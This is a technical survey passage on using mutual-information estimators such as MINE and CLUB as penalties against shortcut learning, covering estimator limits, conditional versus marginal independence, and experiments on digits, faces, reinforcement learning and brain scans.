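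A critic with hidden layers can represent a square, so an encoder could not rely on this code for long. But even a flexible critic may lag behind the encoder. The best critic for the digit and thickness labels gives an estimate of 0.495 nats on the training distribution and −2.16 when the correlation is reversed. An encoder that swapped which feature value stands for "thick" would lower the estimate by that full amount without removing any information. The critic would then adapt, and the encoder could swap back. Training the critic for 80 steps per encoder update, as Ragonesi and colleagues did, makes this cycling less likely but does not rule it out.

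### The ln N limit

Some limits apply to every estimator, however good its critic. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, a result that had circulated since 2018, considered any procedure that takes $N$ samples and returns a number meant as a safe lower bound. Safe means that, whatever the distribution, the number is below the true mutual information with probability at least 99%. They proved that for $N \ge 50$ such a procedure returns at most

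$$2\ln N + 5$$

with probability at least 96%, even if the true value is far higher. For the 19,504 training images of the digit experiment the limit is 24.8 nats. For a batch of 64 it is 13.3.

The argument is simplest for the KL divergence $D(P\,\|\,Q)$, where the limit is $\ln N$. Suppose someone knows $P$ exactly and has $N$ samples from $Q$. Compare $Q$ with a mixture that draws from $P$ with probability $1/N$ and from $Q$ otherwise. The mixture gives every outcome at least $1/N$ of the probability that $P$ gives it, so the divergence from $P$ to the mixture is at most $\ln N$. With probability at least one quarter, none of the $N$ samples from the mixture comes from $P$, and the data then look exactly like data from $Q$. A procedure that is safe for the mixture must therefore usually stay below $\ln N$ on data from $Q$ too.

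In MINE, the difficulty comes from rare shuffled pairs with very high scores, which can dominate the average of $e^T$ but can easily be missing from a finite sample. McAllester and Stratos also found the mistake in MINE's sample-size theorem, which had appeared to contradict their result.

The limit matters most when there is a lot of information to measure. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* that methods that maximise mutual information suit settings where there is little of it, because a tight bound needs a sample size exponential in the information. A shortcut penalty is meant to reduce the information to zero, and digit class and thickness share only 0.495 nats, so the theorem is a weak objection to this use of MINE.

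Two learned branches can share much more information than the labels do. For example, two Gaussian branches with 128 features each would share 18.4 nats if each feature had a correlation of 0.5 with its counterpart. When the branches share this much, an estimate that is too low may still give the encoder a useful direction.

A more serious problem is that showing a shortcut is gone requires an upper bound, and no distribution-free upper bound exists for continuous features either. If the range of each branch is divided into $M$ equally likely cells, and a secret one-to-one matching decides which cell of $z_c$ goes with each cell of $z_y$, the branches share at least $\ln M$ nats. When $M$ is much larger than $N^2$, the $N$ samples will almost certainly all fall in different cells, and nobody who doesn't know the matching can distinguish them from independent pairs. Gradient descent is unlikely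 to find a code like this, but any claim of near-independence still rests on an assumption about the kinds of dependence the encoder can produce.

### Noise in the estimate

Song and Ermon showed in 2020 that MINE's variance can grow exponentially with the information it estimates. In the version that Fritschek and colleagues give, a perfect critic with $n$ shuffled pairs has a variance in its logarithmic term of at least about

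$$\frac{e^{I}-1}{n}$$

when $n$ is large. To keep the standard deviation of that term down to 0.1 nats, a batch needs at least 64 shuffled pairs when the true value is 0.495, about 14,700 when it is 5, and 2.2 million when it is 10.

This too favours using MINE near zero, but only in absolute terms. For small $I$, the formula gives a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{I/n}$, which falls more slowly than $I$. In Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment experiment, a probe recovered race with 56% accuracy, which implies at least 0.007 nats of remaining information. At that level, the standard deviation for a batch of 64 is at least 0.010 nats, larger than the information being estimated. The encoder averages over many batches during training, so it may still remove such traces, but a single batch estimate can't show whether it has.

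Song and Ermon's remedy, an estimator called SMILE, clips $e^T$ to between $e^{-\tau}$ and $e^{\tau}$ when computing the second term. This limits the variance, but the estimate can then be above or below the true value. Fritschek and colleagues describe the choice of $\tau$ as an open practical problem. At the commonly used $\tau = 5$, clipping would make no difference for the digit labels, because the best critic's scores, 0.642 and −2.303, are both between −5 and 5.

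MINE's batch estimate is not a strict lower bound either. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) credits this point to Poole and colleagues (2019). The estimate may be too low because the critic misses some dependence, or too high because of sampling error and overfitting, and the value alone is not enough to tell which. The lower-bound objection is therefore somewhat too simple for MINE in practice, but correcting it does not make the estimate much more trustworthy.

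### CLUB, an upper bound

Cheng and colleagues tried to bound the information from above. Their contrastive log-ratio upper bound (CLUB) is

$$I_{\text{CLUB}} = \mathbb{E}_P[\ln p(z_c\mid z_y)] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\ln p(z_c\mid z_y)].$$

The first term measures how probable an image's shortcut features are given its own task features, and the second measures how probable they are given another image's task features.

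The proof takes two steps. Mutual information equals the first term minus $\mathbb{E}[\ln p(z_c)]$, so the gap between the bound and the true value is

$$I_{\text{CLUB}} - I = \mathbb{E}[\ln p(z_c)] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\ln p(z_c\mid z_y)].$$

The marginal $p(z_c)$ is the average of $p(z_c\mid z_y)$ over all values of $z_y$. Since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, the gap is never negative, and it is zero only when the branches are independent.

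The gap can also be written as $D(Q\,\|\,P)$, the KL divergence with its arguments swapped, and this shows how loose the bound can be.

| Pair of variables | True information (nats) | Exact CLUB (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, correlation 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Digit class and thickness, 95% agreement | 0.495 | 1.325 |
| Gaussian, correlation 0.9 | 0.830 | 4.263 |
| $z_y$ and its square | 0.637 | infinite |

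Two binary labels can share at most 0.693 nats, so 1.325 is useless as a measurement. The last row is infinite because shuffling produces pairs that never occur together in the data, such as $z_y = 0$ with $z_c = 1$. A loose upper bound is less harmful as a penalty, since pushing it to zero would still force the true value to zero. CLUB also has a practical advantage over MINE because, for a given density, it is an average of log-probabilities, so a batch gives an unbiased estimate and no exponential weights can dominate it.

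### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee requires the exact conditional density $p(z_c\mid z_y)$. In the information bottleneck this density has a known formula, because the encoder adds Gaussian noise of known size, but for two learned branches it is unknown. Cheng and colleagues therefore train another network to approximate it with $q(z_c\mid z_y)$, usually a Gaussian whose mean and variance depend on $z_y$. Each training step first improves $q$ by maximum likelihood on the current features, then updates the encoder to reduce the estimate.

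Let $\tilde q$ be the joint distribution that combines $q$ with the true distribution of $z_y$. The error of the learned version is then

$$I_{\text{learned}} - I = D(Q\,\|\,\tilde q) - D(P\,\|\,\tilde q).$$

The estimate is an upper bound only if the learned model $q$ is at least as close to the matched pairs as to the shuffled ones. If $q$ does not depend on $z_y$, the two terms of CLUB are equal and the estimate is zero, however dependent the branches are. This can happen with the squared variable if $q$ is a Gaussian with constant variance and a mean that is linear in $z_y$. The best-fitting slope is exactly zero because $z_y$ and its square are uncorrelated. The estimate is then zero when the true value is 0.637, the same error as with the restricted MINE critic.

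Cheng and colleagues answer that a good approximation limits the damage. If the average divergence between the true conditional density and $q$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the estimate either remains an upper bound or is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. This is correct, but users can't easily check how large $\varepsilon$ is. The likelihood measures how well $q$ predicts the shortcut features, but $\varepsilon$ also depends on how predictable they are in principle, which is unknown. The encoder also changes the features after each fit. If it swapped the code for thickness while $q$ was still fitted to the old code, the estimate for the digit labels would move from 1.325 to −1.325.

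In simulations with 20-dimensional Gaussian variables, Cheng and colleagues found that CLUB had the lowest bias of the estimators compared, for true mutual information from 2 to 10 nats. For these distributions, the exact CLUB bound is 4.4 nats when the true value is 2 and 34.4 when it is 10. In the second case the exact bound is off by about 24 nats, a larger error than always answering zero would give. The learned estimator probably did well because its small network, with 15 hidden units, had not fitted the conditional density closely. Its accuracy in this test is therefore not evidence that the upper-bound guarantee held.

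### MINE and CLUB as penalties

Cheng and colleagues also compared the two methods while minimising each estimate during training. Their first comparison repeats the MNIST information bottleneck experiment. Test error was 1.17% with MINE, 1.12% with the exact CLUB and 1.06% with its best learned variant. The largest difference is 11 images out of 10,000, and Belghazi and colleagues had reported 1.11% for MINE with a plain Gaussian encoder, so this comparison is weak evidence that either method is better.

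The second comparison is closer to the shortcut problem. One branch predicts the class of an image, the other predicts which of two datasets it comes from, and a penalty reduces the mutual information between the two branches. The classifier has class labels for the first dataset only, and the table gives its accuracy on the second. Sampled CLUB compares each image with one randomly chosen image instead of with the whole batch.

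| Accuracy (%) | MINE | CLUB | CLUB, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → digits blended into photographs | 88.4 | 93.7 | 94.6 |
| MNIST → USPS digits | 98.1 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| USPS → MNIST | 94.8 | 97.7 | 98.1 |
| House numbers → MNIST | 83.4 | 89.7 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL photographs | 77.9 | 78.7 | 79.1 |
| STL → CIFAR-10 | 70.5 | 71.8 | 72.3 |

CLUB did better in all six cases, by up to 7.2 points in its sampled form. This is the best evidence that CLUB can be a better penalty than MINE, but it comes from CLUB's inventors, who did not report variation between runs or measure how much information the branches still shared.

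Being an upper bound can't be the whole explanation, because the comparison included two older upper bounds with learned densities, and they reached only 76.4% and 76.2% on the blended digits, well below MINE. One of them, a leave-one-out bound from Poole and colleagues, had been nearly as accurate as CLUB in the Gaussian simulations. But it was numerically unstable as a penalty, and its training loss did not fall on the transfer from house numbers to MNIST. An estimator's accuracy on fixed distributions is thus a poor guide to how it behaves when an encoder is minimising it.

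Later users of CLUB have not always seen large gains. In *Disentangled Speaker Representation Learning via Mutual Information Minimization*, Mun, Han and colleagues (2022) separated a speaker's voice from the recording device, and acknowledged that their learned CLUB is not a guaranteed upper bound. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. With a pretrained encoder, the rate was 7.08% when training on the speaker labels alone, 7.15% with the two classification losses, 7.03% after adding a penalty between the branches, and 6.95% after also adding penalties between each branch and the other's label. Without pretraining, the full method did slightly worse than the speaker loss alone, at 11.95% compared with 11.83%.

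### Estimators of 2025 and 2026

Abdelaleem and colleagues tested neural estimators on pairs of 500-dimensional vectors that shared 4 bits (2.77 nats) of information. They generated the vectors by passing correlated variables through fixed random networks. With 10 underlying variables, the estimates came close to the true value from a few hundred samples. With 100, the estimators recovered only part of the information even from about 100,000 samples, and with 500 the estimates stayed far too low. Because the total information was fixed, using more variables made the correlation in each one weaker. The distributions were also fixed, and no encoder was trained to lower the estimate, but the result suggests another way a penalty could fail. An encoder could lower the estimate by spreading the shortcut information thinly over many features instead of removing it.

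They also address when to stop training the critic. On a finite dataset, the estimate for the training samples keeps rising and passes the true value with no visible sign. The estimate for held-out samples rises at first, then collapses as the critic overfits. They report the training estimate from the epoch where the held-out estimate peaks. To detect remaining bias, they split the data into one to ten equal parts, estimate the information in each part, and check whether the results change linearly with the number of parts. If so, they extrapolate to an infinite sample; otherwise, they report that the estimation has failed.

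On pairs of noisy MNIST images that shared only the digit class, this procedure gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs, where the true value is about 3.3. But splitting the data this way requires training 55 critics for each critic size. The procedure can assess a finished encoder, but running it at every update is infeasible.

Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *MIST*, avoided training a critic for each dataset. They trained a single network on 625,000 synthetic datasets with known mutual information to predict the value directly from a set of samples. On small datasets of 10 to 500 samples, it was far more accurate than MINE. With 300 to 500 samples from types of distribution seen in training, its mean squared error was 0.28, while MINE's was about 120,000. True values in that test ranged from 0 to 40, so some of MINE's estimates must have diverged. On types of distribution not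 seen in training, MIST's error rose to 8.8, not far below the 12 of canonical correlation analysis, a classical linear method.

MIST is fast and differentiable, which would make it attractive as a penalty. But Gritsai and colleagues ran Song and Ermon's three consistency tests on it, and it roughly passed only the one for independent variables. It failed the other two, which check that further processing of the variables adds no information and that two independent copies of a pair carry twice as much information as one pair. An encoder could exploit such inconsistencies by encoding the same information in a form that gets a lower estimate. Gritsai and colleagues call the reliability of estimators during optimisation an open challenge.

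*A Survey of Learn-to-Compute Paradigms for Rate-Distortion-Type Problems* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) still rates the training stability of MINE-based methods as low, because the critic and encoder compete and the gradients have high variance. It rates the stability of variational methods, such as the bottleneck of Alemi and colleagues, as high.

Their experiments are nevertheless fairly encouraging for using the estimate as a penalty. In one, an encoder minimises a MINE estimate of the information that a compressed signal keeps about the original, subject to a limit on the average error. For a Gaussian signal, the smallest possible value is known exactly, so this is one of the few tests where an encoder minimises the estimate and the result can be checked. With five dimensions and batches of 12,800, the minimised estimates followed the theoretical curve, departing from it only where the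 permitted error was small and the required information high. This agrees with the argument, made in reply to McAllester and Stratos, that low values are easier to estimate, though the batches were 200 times larger than a typical batch of 64.

Marouani, Bartosh and Naesseth (2026), in *Contrastive Latent Representation Learning with Denoising Score Matching*, also warn that neural estimators can be unstable to optimise and can lead to collapsed features. Collapse is a failure for the information-maximising methods they discuss, but constant features perfectly satisfy a dependence penalty used on its own. They also point out that stretching or bending a feature reversibly leaves the true mutual information unchanged but can change a neural estimate, which also applies when the estimate is minimised.

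### Checking a finished encoder

Any estimator's final value is weak evidence that the shortcut information is gone, because the encoder was trained to lower that value. Elazar and Goldberg addressed this problem in adversarial training by training a fresh network on the frozen features, which also works for MINE and CLUB.

1. Freeze the encoder and compute both branches for a set of images in which task label and shortcut label are unrelated. On the original digit data, features that encoded only shape would still predict thickness 95% of the time. Divide the images into a training part, a part for deciding when to stop, and a test part.
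2. Train a new critic from random weights on the training part, stop when its estimate on the second part peaks, and compute the estimate on the test part. Repeat with several random seeds and with larger critics, and choose the best critic by its score on the second part.
3. Run the same procedure on shuffled pairs, where the true value is zero, and on an encoder trained with $\lambda = 0$. The first run shows how much of the estimate is noise. The second shows whether the critic can detect the shortcut when it is plainly present.
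4. Train a probe to predict the shortcut label from the task branch alone, again on separate training and test images.

Evaluating the critic on test images matters because it can't overfit to images that had no influence on it. With the best critic for the digit labels and 2,000 shuffled pairs, the upward bias from the logarithm is only about 0.0002 nats. Freezing the encoder also makes the critic's task easier, since the features no longer change. Similarly, when Abdelaleem and colleagues trained critics on features of noisy photographs from a frozen, pretrained network, the estimates settled quickly and hardly depended on the sample size. When they trained the whole network from scratch, the estimates were still rising at about 100,000 samples.

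Researchers already use MINE in this way to study networks trained for other purposes. In *Why DiT Models Underperform as Representation Learners without Long Skip Connections*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much information each layer of an image generator held about the image and about the added noise. They trained each critic for 600 steps, showed the variation across three seeds, and repeated the measurement with different MINE settings.

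The critic measures everything that the branches share, including harmless details such as the slant of a digit, while the probe measures only whether the task branch reveals the annotated shortcut. An encoder can therefore fail the first test and pass the second, and the probe's result matters more if the concern is the annotated shortcut. The probe should be nonlinear, because a linear one would miss the squared code. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which Müller and Berens used on the digit features, is also useful because it has no training process that could get stuck.

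A clearly positive result in either test shows that dependence remains, but a result near zero shows only that these networks found none. A near-zero result is stronger evidence that little dependence remains if the same networks easily detected the shortcut in the encoder trained without a penalty.

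## From 2021: why full independence conflicts with correlated labels

Even a perfect estimator would leave a problem with the objective itself. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, proved that if two labels are correlated in the training data, two branches that predict them perfectly cannot be independent there. Their proof goes through several higher-order information terms, but the data-processing inequality gives a shorter one. Suppose the task branch determines $y$ and the shortcut branch determines $c$. Computing a label from a branch cannot add information, so

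$$I(y;c) \le I(y;z_c) \le I(z_y;z_c).$$

For the digits, the left-hand side is 0.495 nats, so an encoder that reduces the penalty to zero must make at least one branch worse at predicting its label. The inequality does not determine which branch gets worse. The conflict disappears on a balanced test set, but the encoder does not train on that set.

### The 55% ceiling

The loss of accuracy can be severe. Suppose the shortcut branch determines thickness and the task branch is exactly independent of it. Let $\hat y$ be any prediction made from the task branch, and let $u$ be the class that usually goes with the image's thickness (low for thin digits, high for thick ones). Since $u$ depends only on thickness, $\hat y$ is independent of $u$. Thin and thick digits are equally common, so $\hat y = u$ for exactly half the images, whatever rule produces $\hat y$. A correct prediction requires either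 $\hat y = u$ or an image whose class is not the usual one. Hence

$$P(\hat y = y) \le P(\hat y = u) + P(y \ne u) = 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55.$$

Training accuracy on the digit class cannot exceed 55%, even though the digits are legible. If the shortcut branch misjudges thickness for a fraction $e$ of the images, the ceiling rises by at most $2e$, so with 2% errors it is at most 59%. A penalised network that scores far above this on similar data has not made its branches independent. Readers can check for this in later medical benchmarks.

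A task branch can reach the ceiling by recording the digit class for every image with a rare combination of digit and thickness, which is 5% of the data, and for another 5% split evenly between the two common combinations. For the other 90% it outputs a blank, and the classifier guesses. The branch then outputs "low", "high" and blank as often for thin digits as for thick ones, so its output is independent of thickness. The classifier gets 10% + 45% = 55% of the training images right. It would score 76% on the balanced test set and 98% on the inverted set, where nearly all the images have the rare combinations that the branch always records. The branch uses thickness to decide when to output a blank, so a high score on inverted data is weak evidence that a classifier ignores the shortcut.

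### Comparing three solutions

The outcome of the conflict depends on $\lambda$. For example, suppose the shortcut branch encodes thickness exactly. We can then use the summed loss to compare three of the things the task branch could encode.

| Task branch encodes | Cross-entropy for $y$ | $I(z_y;z_c)$ | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit class | 0 | 0.495 | $0.495\lambda$ |
| Thickness | 0.199 | 0.693 | $0.199 + 0.693\lambda$ |
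| Nothing | 0.693 | 0 | $0.693$ |

The digit class gives a lower loss than thickness at every $\lambda$, so the penalty favours the intended feature over the shortcut even though it applies to both. But above about $\lambda = 1.4$, the empty branch gives the lowest loss. If the loss averages the two cross-entropies, as in Müller and Berens, the threshold is about 0.7.

Real encoders have many more options. The mostly blank branch described above has a cross-entropy of 0.624 and no penalty, so its total loss is lower than that of the digit class from about $\lambda = 1.26$. Gradient descent also may not find the solution with the lowest loss. But the comparison suggests why a moderate penalty can help even though it can't reach its target of zero, and why a large one can ruin the classifier.

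### Two correlated measurements

Funke and colleagues calculated the effect exactly in a linear model. Two hidden quantities have a correlation of 0.8, and the model predicts each of them from noisy measurements of both. They compared ordinary regression with the best solutions under marginal independence (independence over the whole training distribution) and under conditional independence (independence once one of the true quantities is known).

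| Solution | Variance explained, correlation 0.8 (%) | Variance explained, correlation 0 (%) | Prediction of the first quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | 91.9 | 87.6 | $0.81x_1 + 0.14x_2$ |
| Marginal independence | 69.8 | 65.0 | $1.07x_1 - 0.46x_2$ |
| Conditional independence | 90.9 | 90.9 | $x_1$ |

Plain regression uses the second measurement to compensate for noise in the first, which helps only while the correlation lasts. Marginal independence forces the model to subtract part of the second measurement, because accurate predictions of correlated quantities would themselves be correlated. It does worse than plain regression on both datasets. Under conditional independence each prediction uses only its own measurement, so a change in the correlation cannot affect its error. (The paper gives a noise variance of 0.01, but its results match 0.1. The 90.9% also corresponds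 to a weight of about 0.91 on $x_1$, not the printed weight of 1.)

The marginal solution does not even stay independent when the correlation between the hidden quantities drops to zero. The model still subtracts, and its two predictions then have a correlation of about −0.73.

### Penalising dependence within each label value

Funke and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with conditional mutual information, which measures the dependence that remains among examples sharing a label value:

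$$I(z_y;z_c\mid y) = \sum_v p(y=v)\; D\big(p(z_y,z_c\mid y=v)\,\|\,p(z_y\mid y=v)\,p(z_c\mid y=v)\big).$$

They add the matching term $I(z_y;z_c\mid c)$. Conditioning on digit class stops thickness from leaking into the task branch, and conditioning on thickness stops digit class from leaking into the shortcut branch.

In the three-solution comparison, a task branch that encodes only the digit class now has zero penalty, because its output is constant among images of the same class. A branch that encodes thickness has a cross-entropy of 0.199 plus a penalty of $0.199\lambda$, and the empty branch still has a loss of 0.693. The digit-class branch has the lowest loss of the three at every $\lambda$.

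A causal graph justifies the choice of condition. Funke and colleagues assume that the two labels are correlated because of a common cause, and that each branch depends only on its own label. The only path between the branches then runs from $z_y$ to $y$, through the common cause to $c$, and then to $z_c$. Conditioning on either label blocks this path. Any remaining dependence must come from something else, such as thickness encoded in the task branch or, as with the marginal penalty, a harmless detail that both branches encode.

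Conditional independence also explains the stable accuracy. If the shortcut branch determines thickness and the conditional penalty is zero, then

$$P(\hat y = y \mid y, c) = P(\hat y = y\mid y).$$

Within each class (low or high digits), the classifier is equally accurate on thin and thick digits. Its accuracy therefore stays the same when the frequency of each combination of class and thickness changes, provided that the class proportions and the images within each combination do not change. A branch that carries no information also satisfies this equation, so training still needs the cross-entropy.

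The main change from the two-branch training loop for the marginal penalty is in the shuffling. Funke and colleagues group the images by digit class and shuffle $z_c$ within each group rather than across the whole batch, so a low digit's task features are paired only with the shortcut features of other low digits. They then do the same, grouping by thickness. The network that distinguishes matched from shuffled pairs also receives the label value that defines the group.

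Funke and colleagues used an ordinary adversarial discriminator, which detects dependence but doesn't estimate it in nats. MINE's critic could replace the discriminator and use the same shuffling.

The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of labels and label values, whereas it is constant for the marginal penalty. The method also needs discrete labels, because hardly any examples in a batch share the same value of a continuous label. However, an image can be included in the shuffling for one label even if its other label is missing.

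The discriminator also has to detect leaked thickness from a few examples of the rare combinations. A batch of 100 digits at 95% agreement contains about 50 low digits, of which only two or three are thick.

### Occluded digits and smiling faces

In their first image experiment, Funke and colleagues placed two handwritten digits side by side, each a 3 or an 8, and covered parts of them with grey patches. The two digits usually matched in the training data. A partly covered 8 can look like a 3, so the neighbouring digit becomes a useful clue. Plain training and the marginal penalty both did badly when the correlation changed, while accuracy with the conditional penalty stayed much more stable. Plain training did well when little was covered. In the linear model, its accuracy fell most with strong correlations and intermediate noise.

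The second experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with sex and smiling as the two labels. Funke and colleagues selected 10,260 training images so that the labels had a correlation of 0.8, with most of the men smiling and most of the women not smiling. The table gives the error rates on held-out photographs with the same correlation.

| Error (%) | Women, not smiling (common) | Men, smiling (common) | Women, smiling (rare) | Men, not smiling (rare) |
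|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 4 | 5 | 33 | 49 |
| Marginal penalty | 24 | 28 | 11 | 26 |
| Conditional penalty | 9 | 9 | 19 | 25 |

The conditional penalty roughly halved the error rate on non-smiling men, from 49% to 25%, while the error rate on the common groups rose from 4–5% to 9%. The marginal penalty also reduced errors on the rare groups, but it made the classifier misclassify about a quarter of the examples in the common groups. The mostly blank branch for the digits has the same pattern of errors.

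With the four groups weighted equally, the average error was 22.8% with plain training, 22.3% with the marginal penalty and 15.5% with the conditional one. If each rare group made up 45% of a test set and each common group 5%, the average errors would be 37%, 19% and 21%. The marginal penalty would then have a slightly lower error than the conditional one, so a comparison on such inverted data alone would hide most of the harm it does.

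The differences between groups are large, but Funke and colleagues do not report how much these error rates varied between runs. Their encoder was also a small network with 50 units per hidden layer, which may rely on correlations more than a stronger one would. In a separate measurement, they trained five models per method with a single feature in each branch, then measured the dependence between the branches on uncorrelated photographs. The mutual-information score was 0.302 for plain training, 0.111 for the marginal penalty and 0.042 for the conditional penalty, with margins of at most 0.052. Requiring independence on correlated data therefore left more dependence on uncorrelated data than requiring the weaker conditional independence did.

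### When marginal independence is the right target

Funke and colleagues call conditional independence the correct notion for correlated data. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues reached a more qualified conclusion in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021). They wanted predictions that would stay the same if only the shortcut in an example changed, a property they call counterfactual invariance. They found that the independence conditions such predictions have to satisfy depend on how the data came about.

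- If the label causes the input, the predictions must be independent of the shortcut among examples with the same label. The digits fit this case, because the digit someone intends to write determines the strokes.
- If the input causes the label, and an unobserved common cause links the label to the shortcut, the predictions must be marginally independent of the shortcut. An example is predicting from a review's text whether readers will vote it helpful, with the review's sentiment as the shortcut. Book reviews may be more positive, and book buyers may also vote "helpful" more readily.
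- If the input causes the label but the correlation comes from how someone selected the data, the condition is conditional independence again, provided the shortcut has no other connection with the label.

The second case is consistent with the impossibility result. Part of the helpfulness vote depends on what kind of people buy books, and features unaffected by sentiment cannot predict that part. Marginal independence still lowers training accuracy, but the lost accuracy came from a correlation that may not hold elsewhere.

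Veitch and colleagues tested this on text classifiers, using a penalty on differences between distributions instead of mutual information. In one experiment, they replaced common words such as "the" with altered versions that carried information about an artificial shortcut. Switching the shortcut in test reviews changed 1.4% of the predicted labels with the best conditional penalty and 2.8% with the best marginal one. Strong marginal penalties also greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. In a more natural test, the model predicted whether the reviewed product was clothing, and they swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews. Here the product causes the text, and the marginal penalty made the predictions more sensitive to sentiment than they were without a penalty. When the task was predicting helpfulness votes, the marginal penalty gave the most robust accuracy, as their theory predicts.

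Even the right independence condition does not guarantee counterfactual invariance. According to *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023), conditional independence implies nothing about how close a predictor is to being counterfactually invariant. Suppose half the digits slant left and half slant right, regardless of class and thickness. Let a feature be 1 for thick left-slanting and thin right-slanting digits, and 0 for the rest. The feature is independent of thickness within each class, yet changing only a digit's thickness always flips it. A penalty based on shuffled pairs cannot detect this effect if the shortcut branch encodes only thickness, but editing the images and comparing the predictions would reveal it.

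### Reinforcement learning without labels

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, usually without labels for the properties of what it sees. In *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023) adapted the conditional penalty by using the agent's past in place of a label. For each feature, they conditioned on its previous value and the agent's previous action. In their causal graph, conditioning on the full history of both would block every path between two features. They used only one time step because longer histories slowed learning.

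These conditions are continuous, so exact matches are rare. Dunion and colleagues instead find the five examples in the batch with the most similar conditions and exchange features with them. This added 67% to the running time on average. The same approach could also handle continuous shortcut labels, though it would treat similar values as equal.

They tested the method on simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pole attached to a cart. Each task had two versions of the body that needed different actions, for instance because their poles had different lengths. In training, one version was blue 95% of the time and the other was green 95% of the time. The table gives the average reward per episode right after they reversed the colours, with standard errors over five runs. The middle column is an earlier method that assumes independent features.

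| Task | No penalty | Method assuming independence | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 233 ± 25 | 577 ± 152 | 746 ± 78 |
| Walker | 461 ± 51 | 543 ± 115 | 794 ± 36 |
| Spinning finger | 634 ± 123 | 755 ± 76 | 940 ± 19 |
| Hopper | 686 ± 171 | 624 ± 167 | 826 ± 16 |

The conditional penalty had the highest average on all four tasks, though its lead on the hopper was within the uncertainty. It also improved rewards before the colours changed. On the cart and pole, removing the condition from the penalty worsened results before and after the reversal. This is more direct evidence that the condition matters. Performance held up until the colour correlation reached 0.99, where it deteriorated but was still better than without the penalty.

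### Correlations hidden inside a label value

If a label covers several kinds of example, conditioning on it leaves the same conflict within the label. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, studied coloured digits where the task is to tell even from odd. Most of the 4s and 3s are red, and most of the 8s, 2s and 9s are blue. The mutual information between parity and colour is only about 0.01 nats, so the labels look almost unrelated. But among digits of the same parity, the mutual information between digit and colour is about 0.35 nats.

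The proof from the start of this section applies again within each parity class. If $m$ is the individual digit, and the branches determine $m$ and colour, then

$$I(z_y;z_c\mid y) \ge I(m;c\mid y) > 0.$$

Removing the conditional dependence therefore forces the encoder to lose information about the digit or its colour. Hu and Chen compared the methods on seven datasets and reversed the correlations at test time in the three image datasets.

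| Accuracy (%) | Coloured digits | Coloured clothing | Dogs on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 79.2 ± 0.9 | 77.8 ± 1.5 | 55.6 ± 2.0 |
| Marginal penalty | 56.9 ± 4.0 | 62.1 ± 3.0 | 52.3 ± 4.8 |
| Conditional penalty | 58.5 ± 2.3 | 61.8 ± 5.3 | 53.0 ± 8.2 |
| Hu and Chen's method | 85.2 ± 2.7 | 84.1 ± 3.2 | 68.3 ± 5.2 |

Conditioning on the label gave no clear advantage over the marginal penalty, and both penalties did far worse than plain training on the digit and clothing datasets. The other four datasets contain recordings from motion sensors and machines. On three of them, the conditional penalty was close to plain training, and on the fourth it was six points better.

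The theorem alone does not explain the poor accuracy, because a task branch that encoded only parity would satisfy the conditional penalty and still classify every digit correctly. Networks probably recognise individual digits before computing parity, and the penalty disrupts those intermediate features before the encoder learns to encode parity alone. The failure would then come from training, and might vary with the architecture and $\lambda$.

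Hu and Chen's own method searches for subgroups within each label value by clustering the features, then penalises dependence within each cluster. If a cluster mixes several kinds of example, the same conflict returns, so the method also learns weights that protect useful information and help to split such clusters. It was the most accurate on all seven datasets, but it has many more components than the simple penalty, and the evidence comes only from Hu and Chen. Of the methods they timed, it and the label-conditioned penalty took the longest to train.

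*CAD-VAE* (2025) adds a third branch for information relevant to both labels and conditions the penalty on that branch. Both predictions can use this shared branch. The design avoids forcing correlated information out of the features, but the classifier can still rely on the shortcut if the shared branch contains it.

All of these methods require someone to decide which correlation is unwanted, as Funke and colleagues acknowledge about theirs. If the correlation will hold wherever people use the model, removing it only lowers accuracy. In the linear example, someone who expected the correlation to stay at 0.8 should choose plain regression, which explains 91.9% of the variance instead of 90.9%.

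## 2023 to 2026: tests on medical images against simpler methods

Medical images are prone to shortcuts because hospitals collect them under varying conditions. If a hospital scanned most male patients on an older, noisier machine and most female patients on a newer one, a network could predict sex from the noise. Fay, Yang and colleagues gave this example in *Avoiding shortcut-learning by mutual information minimization in deep learning-based MR image processing* (2023), where they applied the two-branch method to brain scans.

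Their encoder has four convolutional layers and four fully connected ones. They split its output into two equal halves, one for each branch, and use MINE for the penalty between them. They update the critic twice for each encoder update, compared with the 80 times Ragonesi and colleagues used for digits.

The 8,326 scans came from two large population studies, UK Biobank and the German National Cohort (NAKO). The task was to predict sex, and the shortcut was the study a scan came from, with 90% of the women from UK Biobank and 90% of the men from NAKO. When Fay and colleagues reversed these proportions, accuracy fell by 15% without the penalty and by less than 0.1% with it. They also tried to predict each label from the half of the features meant for the other label. Accuracy was around 63% without the penalty and 54% with it, compared with 50% for guessing. The trend was the same when the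 task was to predict age group and the shortcut was sex.

A longer paper by Fay, Cobos and colleagues (2023), *Avoiding Shortcut-Learning by Mutual Information Minimization in Deep Learning-Based Image Processing*, extended the tests to five datasets, two of them non-medical. The brain-scan experiment compared the method only with the same network trained without a penalty, so a simpler remedy might have worked as well.

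### Rebalancing, distance correlation and MMD

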